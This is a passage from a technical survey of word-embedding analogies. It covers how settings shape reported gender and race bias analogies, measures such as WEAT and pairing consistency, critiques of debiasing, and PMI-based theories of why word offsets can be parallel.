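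Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula has no explicit need for an exclusion rule, but it can't return "doctor" either. The offset from doctor to itself is zero, and the formula gives it the lowest score short of a negative one. Nissim and colleagues therefore tested how the other settings affect its answer. They asked man : woman :: doctor : ? and varied the distance threshold and the number of words searched:

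| Threshold δ | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | 500,000 words or all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

The original threshold and vocabulary limit give "midwife". Doubling the vocabulary to 100,000 brings in "gynecologist", the 51,839th most frequent word, which is then the top result at every threshold in the table. With the smaller vocabularies, tightening the threshold to 0.8 rules out both "nurse" and "midwife" and leaves "doctors". Loosening it to 1.2 produces "woman", one of the words in the question.

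No setting is obviously correct. For analogies about capitals or plurals, a researcher could choose the threshold that gets the most questions right, but questions about bias have no correct answers to score against. A researcher who tried several settings and published only one could therefore present the same vectors as sexist or as harmless.

Still, the table casts more doubt on any particular quoted word than on the general claim. Apart from "doctors" and "woman", every answer is a medical occupation associated with women, as staff or patients. The settings mainly determine which of these words appears.

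(The first preprint describes the threshold as rejecting words too close to the input word. It does the reverse, rejecting words too far away, and the published paper describes it correctly. "Brilliant" beat "magnificent" as the masculine counterpart of "lovely" in Bolukbasi and colleagues' results because the formula ranks pairs by the direction of the offset and gives no extra credit for closeness.)

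### Which answer to report

*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Yao Chong and colleagues, 2019) is the clearest example of selective reporting. It extended Bolukbasi and colleagues' method of removing bias, which covered two genders, to several racial and religious groups, and illustrated the problem with analogies from vectors trained on Reddit posts. That year, the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed analogies from the paper in the opening speech at the association's conference in Florence.

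The analogy in the title of Manzini and colleagues' paper came from a mistake. They meant to ask black : caucasian :: criminal : ?, but accidentally asked caucasian : black :: criminal : ?. They found "police" among the answers and reported it as the counterpart for white people, but their search had linked "police" with "black" and "criminal" with "caucasian". They confirmed the error to Nissim and colleagues.

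The reversed question should have produced evidence against Manzini and colleagues' claim, or at least nothing useful. It still produced a publishable example because they looked through the highest-ranked answers for one that seemed biased. A list of words related to "criminal" is likely to contain a suitable answer whichever way the question runs, so this method is a weak test of their hypothesis.

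Manzini and colleagues corrected the direction of the query in a second version of the paper and reported "lawful" as the answer to the question they had originally intended. Nissim and colleagues found in the preprint that "lawful" ranked 13th, and 40th when they replaced "caucasian" with the more common word "white". The first two answers were "legal" and "statutory". These may reflect phrases like "criminal law" more than any belief about people, which readers could easily miss if they saw only "lawful".

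For their published paper, Nissim and colleagues examined six analogies from the second version, averaging each answer's rank over the five sets of vectors that Manzini and colleagues had used. In five of the six, the input word b ranked above the reported answer. In three, Manzini and colleagues had skipped the top answer and reported another from the top ten. They had said that they picked examples by hand, but readers who saw only the chosen words couldn't tell which ones they had skipped.

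The third version used new questions, and the gap between the search results and the reported answers was much larger. For a question about Christians, Muslims and the word "familial", the top five answers were "familial", "domestic", "marital", "bilateral" and "mutual", but the paper reported a word about war with an average rank of 7,172. Another question already contained an antisemitic stereotype, so a prejudiced answer could hardly show where the prejudice came from.

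It is unclear which method Manzini and colleagues used for these searches. Nissim and colleagues tried all three methods they were comparing, and with each, four of the six reported answers were missing from the top ten. The rank of 7,172 comes from the offset method, which reproduced the published results best. The paper kept its title after the correction, although neither corrected list includes the title's analogy.

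These errors discredit the illustrations, but don't by themselves show that the method for removing bias fails. Nissim and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an answer from further down the list also report every answer above it.

### Evidence of bias without analogies

Nissim and colleagues criticize the use of analogies as evidence of bias, but they say explicitly that embeddings encode human biases and that these deserve attention. Other researchers have measured such biases without using analogies.

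Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test. In the original, people sort words into categories as fast as they can, and researchers infer that two concepts are linked in people's minds if the sorting is quicker when the concepts go together. The Word Embedding Association Test uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time. To find out whether men's names are more closely associated with careers and women's names with families, it gives each name w a score:

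$$
s(w) = \underset{c \,\in\, \text{career words}}{\text{mean}} \cos(w, c)\ -\ \underset{f \,\in\, \text{family words}}{\text{mean}} \cos(w, f)
$$

The score is positive if the name is closer on average to words like "salary" and "office" than to words like "home" and "wedding". The effect size, which can't exceed 2, is the average score of the men's names minus that of the women's names, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores.

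With eight names for each gender and eight words for each topic, the effect size was 1.81. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers considered other ways of dividing the 16 names into two groups of eight. Fewer than one in a thousand divisions gave a difference as large. The test used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and the Google News vectors also gave large effects.

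This test leaves less room for selection than an analogy does. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took their word lists from earlier psychological studies and predicted the direction of each result in advance. Every word on the lists counts towards the score, so nobody can pick a convenient word from the output.

They also compared the vectors with the real workforce. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a word's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in 2015 US labour statistics. This suggests that much of what researchers call bias in the vectors reflects the actual division of jobs. A program that used those associations to rank job applicants could treat people unfairly even if the associations were statistically accurate.

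Researchers who abandon analogies still have to choose which words represent gender. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) applied four measures of bias to 320 professions, using ten different word pairs for each measure, such as she and he or her and his. Changing the pair often changed whether a profession counted as male or female. Agreement among the pairs ranged from 0.29 to 0.45, depending on the measure, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) describes similar findings by Maria Antoniak and David Mimno, who examined 178 gender pairs from earlier research and urged others to document their choice.

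One response is to generate the tests automatically. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents a method that does this from a set of word vectors and a list of names. The paper points out that an American expert might never think to test for caste discrimination against people with certain Indian surnames. In a survey, people found the associations produced by the method largely consistent with human stereotypes.

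The vectors can also keep a bias that analogies no longer reveal. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender from words that should be neutral. They acknowledged that "gender pair differences are not parallel in practice", so they combined the offsets of ten pairs, including he and she, into one gender direction g of length 1. They then removed each neutral word's component along it:

$$
w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g
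$$

They then rescaled the results to length 1 and adjusted pairs like grandmother and grandfather so that each neutral word was equally close to both. In their own tests, the share of stereotyped pairs in the top 150 fell from 19 to 6 per cent, and the answer to he : she :: doctor : ? changed from "nurse" to "physician".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained after the treatment. They took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. A program then sorted the treated vectors into two groups by similarity alone, and the groups matched the words' original leanings with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.9 per cent for the untreated vectors. In a second experiment, a classifier trained on 1,000 strongly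 gendered words identified the original leaning of 4,000 others with 89 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Association tests like the one with names and careers also remained statistically significant.

These words were the most strongly gendered in the vocabulary, so accuracy would probably be lower for ordinary words. But the experiments show why debiasing did so little. Removing one direction hardly changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which were also closer to "she" before debiasing.

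Gonen and Goldberg call stereotyped analogies "party tricks". They are more concerned about a program that screens job applications and prefers men because of what it learned from past decisions. It could do so without using any explicitly gendered word, because the other words on a CV would still cluster by gender.

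## Measuring the offsets without the analogy test

Gonen and Goldberg found plenty of gender information in vectors whose stereotyped analogies had mostly disappeared, so an analogy test can miss what the vectors contain. When the king sum fails, the vectors may have no regular offsets, or they may have them and the test is a poor way to find them. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, complained that earlier critics had left it unclear which they meant. They identified the components of the analogy score, then measured the offsets directly.

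### What goes into an analogy score

Let o_a be the offset of the example pair, a* - a, and o_b the offset of the pair in question, b* - b. In the king question these are woman - man and queen - king. The offset method scores the right answer by the cosine between b + o_a and b*. Apart from the lengths in the denominator, that is a dot product, and because b* equals b + o_b, it splits into three parts:

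$$
(b + o_a)\cdot b^* \;=\; \underbrace{b\cdot b^*}_{\text{within-pair similarity}} +\; \underbrace{o_a\cdot o_b}_{\text{offset similarity}} +\; \underbrace{o_a\cdot b}_{\text{same for every answer}}
$$

Within-pair similarity is how close king is to queen, regardless of man and woman. Offset similarity is the part that the parallelogram drawings show. The remaining part, o_a · b, doesn't contain b*, so it adds the same amount to every candidate's score and can't change the ranking.

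In the five-word example with invented vectors, once every vector has length 1, queen's score is 0.67 + 0.13 - 0.07 = 0.73. Closeness to king contributes five times as much as agreement between the offsets. Fournier and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the Google News vectors when they averaged each part over the 40 relations in BATS. Within-pair similarity was the largest part. Offset similarity was almost always smaller, though its average was positive for every relation.

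Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, expressed the same imbalance in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate words. Picking one word out of 400,000 takes 18.6 bits. With GloVe vectors and the Google set, the hint that the answer is close to b supplied 15.3 bits on average, and the offset added 1.8. For the category that contains the king question, the figures were 16.9 and 1.2. On the lexicographic relations in BATS, such as synonyms, the offset added minus 1 bit, doubling the number of candidates.

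But measuring in bits understates how useful the offset is. In the king category, the 1.2 bits from the offset raised the estimated accuracy from 30 to 69 per cent. Nearness to "king" rules out almost the entire vocabulary, but it doesn't distinguish "queen" from "kings".

### When b* can beat b

The same algebra explains why the sum so often returns b when the input words are allowed. For vectors of length 1, the score of b itself is 1 + o_a · b. The part they share cancels, so b* ranks above b only if

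$$
o_a\cdot o_b \;>\; 1 - \cos(b,\ b^*)
$$

The agreement between the offsets has to make up for the distance between b and b*. Fournier and colleagues found that this condition also applies approximately to vectors that haven't been rescaled, because b and b* tend to have similar lengths. In their averages over the BATS relations, the dot product of the offsets was too small to meet it. The king question in the Google News vectors doesn't meet it either. Church gives the similarity of king and queen as 0.65, so the dot product of the two offsets would have to exceed 0.35. It evidently doesn't, since Nissim and colleagues got "king" from those vectors when they lifted the exclusion rule.

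One more step, which is not in the paper by Fournier and colleagues, turns the condition into an angle. When b and b* have length 1, the right-hand side equals half the squared length of o_b. If θ is the angle between the offsets, the condition becomes

$$
\cos\theta \;>\; \frac{|o_b|}{2\,|o_a|}
$$

If the offsets are equally long, the right-hand side is 1/2, and b* ranks above b only when the angle between the offsets is under 60 degrees. In the king example, the offsets are two arrows of equal length from king, one to queen and one to the point king - man + woman. They form two sides of a triangle, and the third side is the distance from queen to that point. The third side is shorter than the other two only if the angle at king is below 60 degrees, so only then is the point closer to queen than to king.

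In the five-word example, both offsets are about 0.82 long and their cosine is 0.2, so they are 78 degrees apart. Their dot product is 0.13, but it would have to exceed 0.33 for the sum to land nearer to queen than to king. This condition is fairly lenient, since two offsets of this length would meet it even at 50 degrees apart, which is far from parallel. Even so, Linzen's sums landed nearest to b 93 per cent of the time, so most of the offsets in his vectors must have failed it.

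Schluter, and Rogers and colleagues, had suspected that b is the word nearest the sum because the offsets are too short to move the sum far. Fournier and colleagues reply that o_a and o_b are usually about equally long, so if one is long enough to get from b to b*, the other should be too. The same follows from the angle form, since shrinking both offsets together leaves the 60 degrees unchanged. They also calculated the score for identical o_a and o_b. The offset part came out about as large as the within-pair part, which implies that a typical offset is roughly as long as a word vector. The sum therefore moves far from b, but in a direction where there are no words, so b is still the nearest word.

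The analogy can fail when the example pair's offset is short but the other pair's is not. If o_a is less than half as long as o_b, the sum b + o_a is closer to b than to the target word, even when the two offsets are parallel, because it lies less than halfway from b to the target.

### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

Offsets that differ too much for the analogy arithmetic to work may still be somewhat similar. To decide how much similarity is meaningful, Fournier and colleagues needed a baseline, which they took from Schluter's picture of word clusters. If all the countries lie in one region and all the capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the one from France to Beijing.

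Some invented coordinates make this concrete. Put France at (0, 1, 0) and China at (0, -1, 0), and try three positions for the capitals:

| Paris | Beijing | Cosine of France-Paris and China-Beijing | Cosine of France-Beijing and China-Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (2, -1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, -1) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (10, 0, 1) | (10, 0, -1) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With Paris at (2, 1, 0), the same step leads from each country to its capital, and swapping the capitals removes that agreement. With Paris at (2, 0, 1), the swap makes no difference, because the vectors separate countries from capitals but have no common step that matches Paris to France rather than to China. Increasing the first coordinate of both capitals from 2 to 10 raises the cosine between the offsets to 0.96 without adding any information about which capital belongs to which country.

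Fournier and colleagues therefore use two measures. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation. With N pairs there are N(N - 1)/2 cosines to average:

$$
\text{concentration} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(o_i,\ o_j)
$$

It would be high for the distant capitals in the example, even though they have no pairing. The pairing consistency score corrects for this by comparing the true pairs with shuffled ones. The program keeps the first word of each of the 50 pairs in a BATS relation and shuffles the second words so that none stays with its original partner. Each set of 50 pairs, true or shuffled, gives 1,225 cosines between offsets.

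The score for comparing the two sets is the probability that a randomly picked true cosine is higher than a randomly picked shuffled one. This equals the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the share of true cosines above a cutoff against the share of shuffled cosines above it, as the cutoff varies. The score is 1 if every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one, 0.5 if shuffling makes no difference, and below 0.5 if the true offsets tend to be less parallel than the shuffled ones. The researchers average the result over 50 shuffles.

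If Schluter were right that analogies succeed largely by chance, the scores should be close to 0.5.

### The scores for word2vec

Fournier and colleagues applied both measures to the Google News vectors. They also built control sets with no real relation. In one, they shuffled the pairs in advance. In another, they joined the first words of one relation to the second words of a different one, such as singular nouns to past-tense verbs. In a third, they replaced the first words with random words.

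| Group in BATS | Concentration: true pairs | Shuffled pairs | Second words from another relation | Random first words | Pairing consistency: true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.090 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.204 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.539 |

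(The mismatched relations in the table come from the same group. Mixing relations from different groups gave similar results.)

The encyclopedic row shows that concentration can be misleading. The true pairs have an average cosine of 0.198, compared with 0.000 for pairs of entirely random words, but pairs with only the first words randomized average 0.204. A Higher average than random pairs is therefore not enough to show that each relation has its own direction. Apparently the second words only need to form a cluster, since offsets from anywhere to one cluster point in partly similar directions.

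Pairing consistency stayed between 0.499 and 0.501 for every control, as expected, and was higher for all four groups of true pairs. For inflections, the cosine between offsets from true pairs is higher than the cosine between offsets from shuffled pairs 85 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the view that analogies succeed by chance. For encyclopedic relations the figure is 56 per cent, and the offsets keep most of their concentration when the pairs are shuffled.

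The offsets are far from parallel in every group. Even the inflectional average of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and b* beats b only when the angle is below 60. The lexicographic average corresponds to 88 degrees. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) describes the parallelism as weak. The offsets are still more parallel than those of mismatched words.

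The encyclopedic average of 0.559 combines gender with animal sounds and the colours of things, so it is a poor guide to how regular the offset from king to queen is.

### Numberbatch, GloVe and the others

The comparison included five more sets of vectors. Dict2vec also learns from dictionaries, and Numberbatch from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. BERT and GPT-2 are language models, and the researchers used only each token's fixed vector, before context affects it. The table gives pairing consistency.

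| Vectors | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| GloVe | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 | 0.550 |
| dict2vec | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.534 |
| Numberbatch | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.552 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 | 0.508 |

Numberbatch has the most regular offsets, with the highest score in every column, but it does worse than word2vec in all four groups of the standard analogy test. It scores 36 per cent against word2vec's 69 on inflections, and 6 per cent against 16 on derivations.

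The test is also a poor guide to which relations have consistent offsets. Word2vec and GloVe both score higher on encyclopedic questions than on derivational ones, yet their derivational offsets are more consistent. Fournier and colleagues think that clustering inflates the encyclopedic scores. Drozd and colleagues got few correct answers when they added an average offset for prefixes and suffixes. The derivational figures suggest that such word pairs do share an offset, but it is only a small part of the difference between the words in each pair.

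Fournier and colleagues conclude that the standard analogy test is flawed and that researchers should abandon it, but that several popular embeddings do encode linguistic regularities in their offsets. Both conclusions are well supported, although the second holds best for grammatical relations. For synonyms and other lexicographic relations, no set of vectors scores above 0.552.

Other researchers have since obtained similar values. Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, trained skip-gram and GloVe on a recent copy of Wikipedia and reported 0.675 for skip-gram and 0.667 for GloVe on BATS as a whole. The four word2vec scores in the table average 0.657, and the GloVe scores average 0.686.

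### What a score above chance leaves open

The pairing consistency score can be high even when the arithmetic usually fails. Word2vec scores 0.851 on inflections, but when Fournier and colleagues allowed the input words as answers, its accuracy on those questions fell from 69 to 10 per cent. The score measures whether true pairs are more parallel than false ones, and both can be far from parallel.

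A score well above 0.5 does not show that a relation has just one direction. In *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization*, Shafaei-Bajestan, Moradipour-Tari and colleagues (2022) calculated the offset from singular to plural for 14,699 English nouns in the Google News vectors and found that the offsets clustered by meaning. The step from one animal to several was similar across animals, but different from the step for people. A relation made up of several such local directions could still score well above 0.5, because many of the true pairs would agree with one another and few of the shuffled ones would.

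Averaging the plural offsets largely cancels them out. The individual offsets have a median length of 2.88, but their average has a length of 0.64, shorter than any of them. The average offset is less than a quarter of the typical distance from singular to plural, so even if it pointed straight at the plural, adding it to a typical singular would give a point closer to the singular. When Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues added it to 11,749 singulars and allowed every word as an answer, the nearest word was the singular every time. When they used a separate average for each of 411 classes of meaning, such as fruit or vehicles, they got 42 plurals right.

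The results are very different when the singular is excluded. With no offset, the plural was then the top answer for 61 per cent of nouns, rising to 70 per cent with the general average and 79 per cent with the class averages. So the plural direction is real and useful, and it works better when calculated separately for each kind of thing the nouns name.

Pairing consistency also does not measure length. Two offsets can point the same way while one is twice as long as the other, in which case the four words form a trapezoid. For this reason, Ri and colleagues treat parallel lines as a more realistic model of analogies than parallelograms. If man, woman, king and queen formed a parallelogram, the step from man to king would also have to equal the step from woman to queen.

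Fournier and colleagues noticed that relations whose words are close together also have higher pairing consistency, so closeness remains a confounding factor, as it was in the analogy test. This is probably unavoidable, because pairing "student" with "dogs" adds the difference between students and dogs to the offset and pulls it away from the plural direction, while "student" and "students" differ in little else. The gap between 0.851 for inflections and 0.559 for encyclopedic relations may therefore partly reflect closeness, and not only how regular the shared offset is.

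Low scores can also result from poor word lists. Mickus, Calò and colleagues (2023), in *„Mann“ is to “Donna” as「国王」is to « Reine »*, gave people a small sample of BATS questions and of versions in six other languages. On the English questions, two trained linguists got 100 per cent of the inflections right but only 63 per cent of the lexicographic relations, and they gave the same answer to just 23 per cent of the lexicographic questions. In one questionable item, tonne is to kilogram as flower is to petal. If people can't agree on what relation two pairs share, parallel offsets would be surprising, and a score of 0.539 is weak evidence that the vectors lack some regularity.

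### Shuffled and random baselines in later studies

Many later studies of language models compare true pairs with random words rather than with shuffled pairs. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) describes a test for a part-whole direction that averages the offsets of all pairs but one, then checks whether the remaining pair aligns with the average better than randomly selected pairs do. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a similar baseline of random word differences and finds that the offset from male to female words stands out clearly from it.

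This is a weaker control, since true pairs can beat random ones merely because the two sets of words lie in different regions. In the word2vec results, random pairs had a concentration of zero, but shuffled inflectional pairs reached 0.111 and shuffled encyclopedic pairs 0.170. To show that "queen" in particular is the counterpart of "king", one would have to compare it with "actress" or "aunt".

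Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) do shuffle the labels in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, which compares descriptions of water, from "icy water" to "boiling water", with temperatures in degrees Celsius in a small language model, gemma-2-2b. They tested whether water offsets that resembled each other corresponded to temperature offsets that also resembled each other. The water offsets were mostly not parallel to the temperature offsets (the average cosine was 0.07), but the correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.62. Randomly reassigned labels gave half that, 0.31 on average, because any two offsets that share an endpoint are alike. At most one in 5,000 reassignments did as well as the true labels, so the result holds up.

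Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, also applied pairing consistency to models trained on recorded speech. They tested whether the offsets between sounds are regular, so that "d" minus "t" plus "p" comes out near "b". Across 96 languages, the models scored higher than conventional acoustic measurements on both pairing consistency and a test of the sum itself. Pairing consistency typically peaked in the middle layers of the network, whereas for two of the three models the sum worked best in the last layer. Choi and colleagues don't explain this difference. They relied mainly on the sum because a language has few pairs of sounds that differ in the same way, and testing pairing consistency would have left them with only 36 of their 236 sets of English sounds.

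## Mathematical explanations of why offsets can be parallel

Word2vec learns only which words tend to occur near each other and isn't trained on analogies, yet the offsets of many related pairs are more parallel than those of mismatched pairs. Most explanations begin with a table of word counts, because Levy and Goldberg proved in a second 2014 paper that word2vec approximately compresses such a table.

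### Pointwise mutual information

Each entry in the table compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$
\text{PMI}(x, w) = \log \frac{P(x, w)}{P(x)\,P(w)} = \log \frac{P(w \mid x)}{P(w)}
$$

P(x, w) is the probability that a pair of neighbouring words, picked at random from the text, consists of x and w. P(w | x) is the probability that a neighbour of x is w. The PMI is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. With logarithms to base 2, a PMI of 3 means the words occur together eight times as often as they would by chance.

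Word2vec arrives at this quantity through negative sampling, with k random pairs for each real pair of neighbours. The odds that a given pair is real are P(x, w) to k P(x)P(w), and the program uses the dot product of the two words' vectors as its estimate of the logarithm of those odds. If training were perfect, every pair would satisfy

$$
v_x \cdot v'_w = \text{PMI}(x, w) - \log k
$$

where v is a word's ordinary vector and v′ its vector as a neighbour. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million such equations. With 200 numbers per vector, the program has only 4 million numbers to satisfy them with, so it has to settle for an approximation. Mathematicians call this factorising the table, because multiplying two small tables of vectors roughly reproduces the large one.

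### From equal ratios to equal offsets

Suppose "she" is eight times as common near "woman" as near "man", and also eight times as common near "queen" as near "king". The simplest explanation of parallel offsets requires the ratios to match in this way for every context word w:

$$
\frac{P(w \mid \text{woman})}{P(w \mid \text{man})} = \frac{P(w \mid \text{queen})}{P(w \mid \text{king})}
$$

The table gives some invented counts that meet this condition. Each is the number of times a context word appears among 10,000 neighbours.

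| Context word | Neighbours of any word | Of man | Of woman | Of king | Of queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 40 | 20 | 160 | 10 | 80 |
| he | 40 | 160 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| crown | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 | 64 |

Dividing each count by the one in the second column and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the PMI. For "she" and "woman", 160/40 is 4, so the PMI is 2. With the context words in the order she, he, crown, the four words have these lists:

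- man: (-1, 2, 0)
- woman: (2, -1, 0)
- king: (-2, 1, 5)
- queen: (1, -2, 5)

Woman minus man and queen minus king are both (3, -3, 0), so king minus man plus woman is exactly queen. The 3 is the logarithm of the shared ratio of 8, and the last coordinate is 0 because "crown" doesn't distinguish the women from the men.

The same argument works for word2vec's shorter vectors if the dot products are exact. Subtracting the equation for man from the one for woman removes log k and P(w), which leaves

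$$
(v_{\text{woman}} - v_{\text{man}}) \cdot v'_w = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{woman})}{P(w \mid \text{man})}
$$

Queen and king give the corresponding equation. If the ratios match for every w, the two offsets have the same dot product with every context vector, so the difference between the offsets has a dot product of zero with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, only the zero vector has this property, so the offsets must be equal.

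Jeffrey Pennington and the other developers of GloVe suggested in 2014 that such ratios explain analogies. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved that, for skip-gram vectors with exact dot products, offsets are equal if and only if the ratios are equal.

One mismatched context word can make the offsets far from parallel. If "bee" is added to the table, with a PMI of 0 for man, woman and king but 5 for queen, then queen minus king becomes (3, -3, 0, 5) and woman minus man becomes (3, -3, 0, 0). The angle between them increases from 0 to 50 degrees. The ratio account therefore predicts that offsets will be less parallel for words with several uses and for relations that affect the surrounding text differently from pair to pair.

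Migdał gives an example in which the ratios seem to hold. "Nice" is about twice as common near "puppy" as near "dog", and about twice as common near "kitten" as near "cat". He still calls the general assumption questionable. The proof shows what properties a text needs for the offsets to match, but doesn't explain why any text would have them.

### Three early theories

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues tried to derive the ratios from a model of writing in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015). In their model, the topic of a text is a point that moves slowly through the space, and the writer is most likely to use words whose vectors line up with it. They also assume that the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Under these assumptions, the dot product of two word vectors approximates the PMI of the words, and small departures from equal ratios have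 little effect. But David Mimno and Laure Thompson found in 2017 that skip-gram vectors are not evenly spread.

Alex Gittens, Dimitris Achlioptas and Michael Mahoney (2017) started from paraphrases, which are single words that can replace a group of words because both appear near the same words. They proved that such a word's vector is the sum of the group's vectors if all words are equally common. They acknowledged that this assumption is unrealistic, since a few words like "the" make up much of any English text. Neither theory's main assumption distinguishes one relation from another, so neither explains why analogies about capitals work so much better than analogies about synonyms.

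Ethayarajh and colleagues avoided both assumptions and looked at distances instead. They defined a shifted version of PMI that also counts how common the pair is overall:

$$
\text{csPMI}(x, y) = \text{PMI}(x, y) + \log P(x, y)
$$

They showed that if the dot products are exact, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as the words' csPMI rises. The result also assumes that every word has the same chance of appearing near itself and that the context vectors are rescaled copies of the word vectors. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, so if the four words form one, man and woman must have the same csPMI as king and queen, and man and king the same as woman and queen.

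Ethayarajh and colleagues' theorem is not quite right in also treating these equalities as enough when the four words lie in one plane. Allen and Hospedales (2019) object in *Analogies Explained* that a parallelogram needs more than equal opposite sides. Even in a plane, the four points can form a bow tie. For example, the offsets from (-2, 0) to (1, 1) and from (-1, 1) to (2, 0) meet all the conditions on distance but point in different directions. The proof about ratios doesn't depend on this claim.

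The theory predicts that analogies fail when csPMI varies a lot within a relation. Across the 14 categories of the Google set, the correlation between that variance and accuracy was -0.70. Accuracy was 95 per cent for common capitals, which had the lowest variance, and 9 per cent for currencies, which had the highest. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the failure on currencies partly to scarce data. A typical country and its currency occurred together 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with about 3,400 times for a common capital and its country. Rare pairs have noisy counts, and word2vec also reproduces their PMI less accurately.

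### Allen and Hospedales's paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales returned to paraphrases without assuming that all words are equally frequent. They allowed a paraphrase to have several words on each side, so "king" and "woman" together can paraphrase "man" and "queen" together. This means that the words around "king" and "woman" when those two appear close together are, on average, the same as the words around "man" and "queen" when they appear close together.

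For any context word c, the PMI of queen differs from the value that king - man + woman predicts by

$$
\rho_c + (\sigma_c - \sigma^*_c) - (\tau - \tau^*)
$$

| Error term | Definition | When it vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase error | $\rho_c = \log \frac{P(c \,\mid\, \text{queen, man})}{P(c \,\mid\, \text{king, woman})}$ | c is equally common around both pairs |
| Conditional independence error | $\sigma_c = \log \frac{P(\text{king, woman} \,\mid\, c)}{P(\text{king} \,\mid\, c)\,P(\text{woman} \,\mid\, c)}$, minus the same for queen and man (σ*) | near c, both pairs depart equally from independence |
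| Independence error | $\tau = \log \frac{P(\text{king, woman})}{P(\text{king})\,P(\text{woman})}$, minus the same for queen and man (τ*) | in the whole text, both pairs depart equally from independence |

Allen and Hospedales extend this result from PMI to word vectors by assuming that compressing the table roughly preserves addition. The log k term from negative sampling cancels because each side has two words.

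The equation holds for any four words with nonzero probabilities, even words that form no analogy, because the error terms add up to the gap. The explanation therefore depends on the errors being small. Allen and Hospedales make the paraphrase error small by definition. They define an analogy as two pairs in which adding and removing the same context turns the first word into the second, and they prove that this is equivalent to the paraphrase. It takes evidence from actual text to determine whether the analogies people recognise satisfy that definition. On this account, an analogy fails when the two pairs don't paraphrase each other, or when they do but their dependence errors don't cancel.

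Their drawing of the king example is more accurate than most because it shows "queen" some way from the corner of the parallelogram. They computed it from text8, a sample of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. Three connected segments, one for each error, join "queen" to the corner. The third axis shows how far each word lies from the plane of the drawing, which preserves a gap that a flat projection would shrink. Related words lie nearby and unrelated ones farther off. The caption calls "queen" the closest word to the sum but doesn't mention the exclusion rule.

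### Fournier and Dunbar's test

Fournier and Dunbar measured the error terms on the same text8 sample, using the pairs in BATS. They chose settings that made word2vec behave as much as possible like a direct factorisation of PMI. They first checked whether compression preserves addition well enough. For the 10,000 most common words, the vector predicted from PMI had an average correlation of 0.64 with the actual one (0.83 for "king"), so they kept that assumption.

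The paraphrases did much worse. Only 16 per cent of the word pairs that the theory needs, such as "king" and "woman", appeared together within a window of five words. For the rest, the error terms are undefined because they contain the logarithm of zero. Word2vec, trained on the same text with the same window, still did about as well as usual on the analogies.

For the pairs that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar tested whether the paraphrase was unusually good. They took a pair like "king" and "woman" and ranked all 100 million pairs of common words by how closely their surroundings matched those of the first pair. If paraphrasing explained the analogies, "man" and "queen" should rank near the top, but the correct pair's average rank ranged from about 700,000 to 52 million, depending on the relation. The paraphrase error was smaller than the combined dependence errors in every relation,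 but apparently not because the correct pairs were unusually good paraphrases.

Some of those poor ranks must be due to sparse data. A sample of this size contains few passages with "king" and "woman" side by side, so estimates of what surrounds them are very noisy. Allen and Hospedales had assumed a large enough text and window, and with unlimited text the correct pairs might rank much higher. But word2vec learned its offsets without unlimited text, so those offsets can't depend on information that the sample barely contains. The test therefore refutes the claim that the equation explains the success of real word vectors, though not the equation itself.

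### Which approximation word2vec learns

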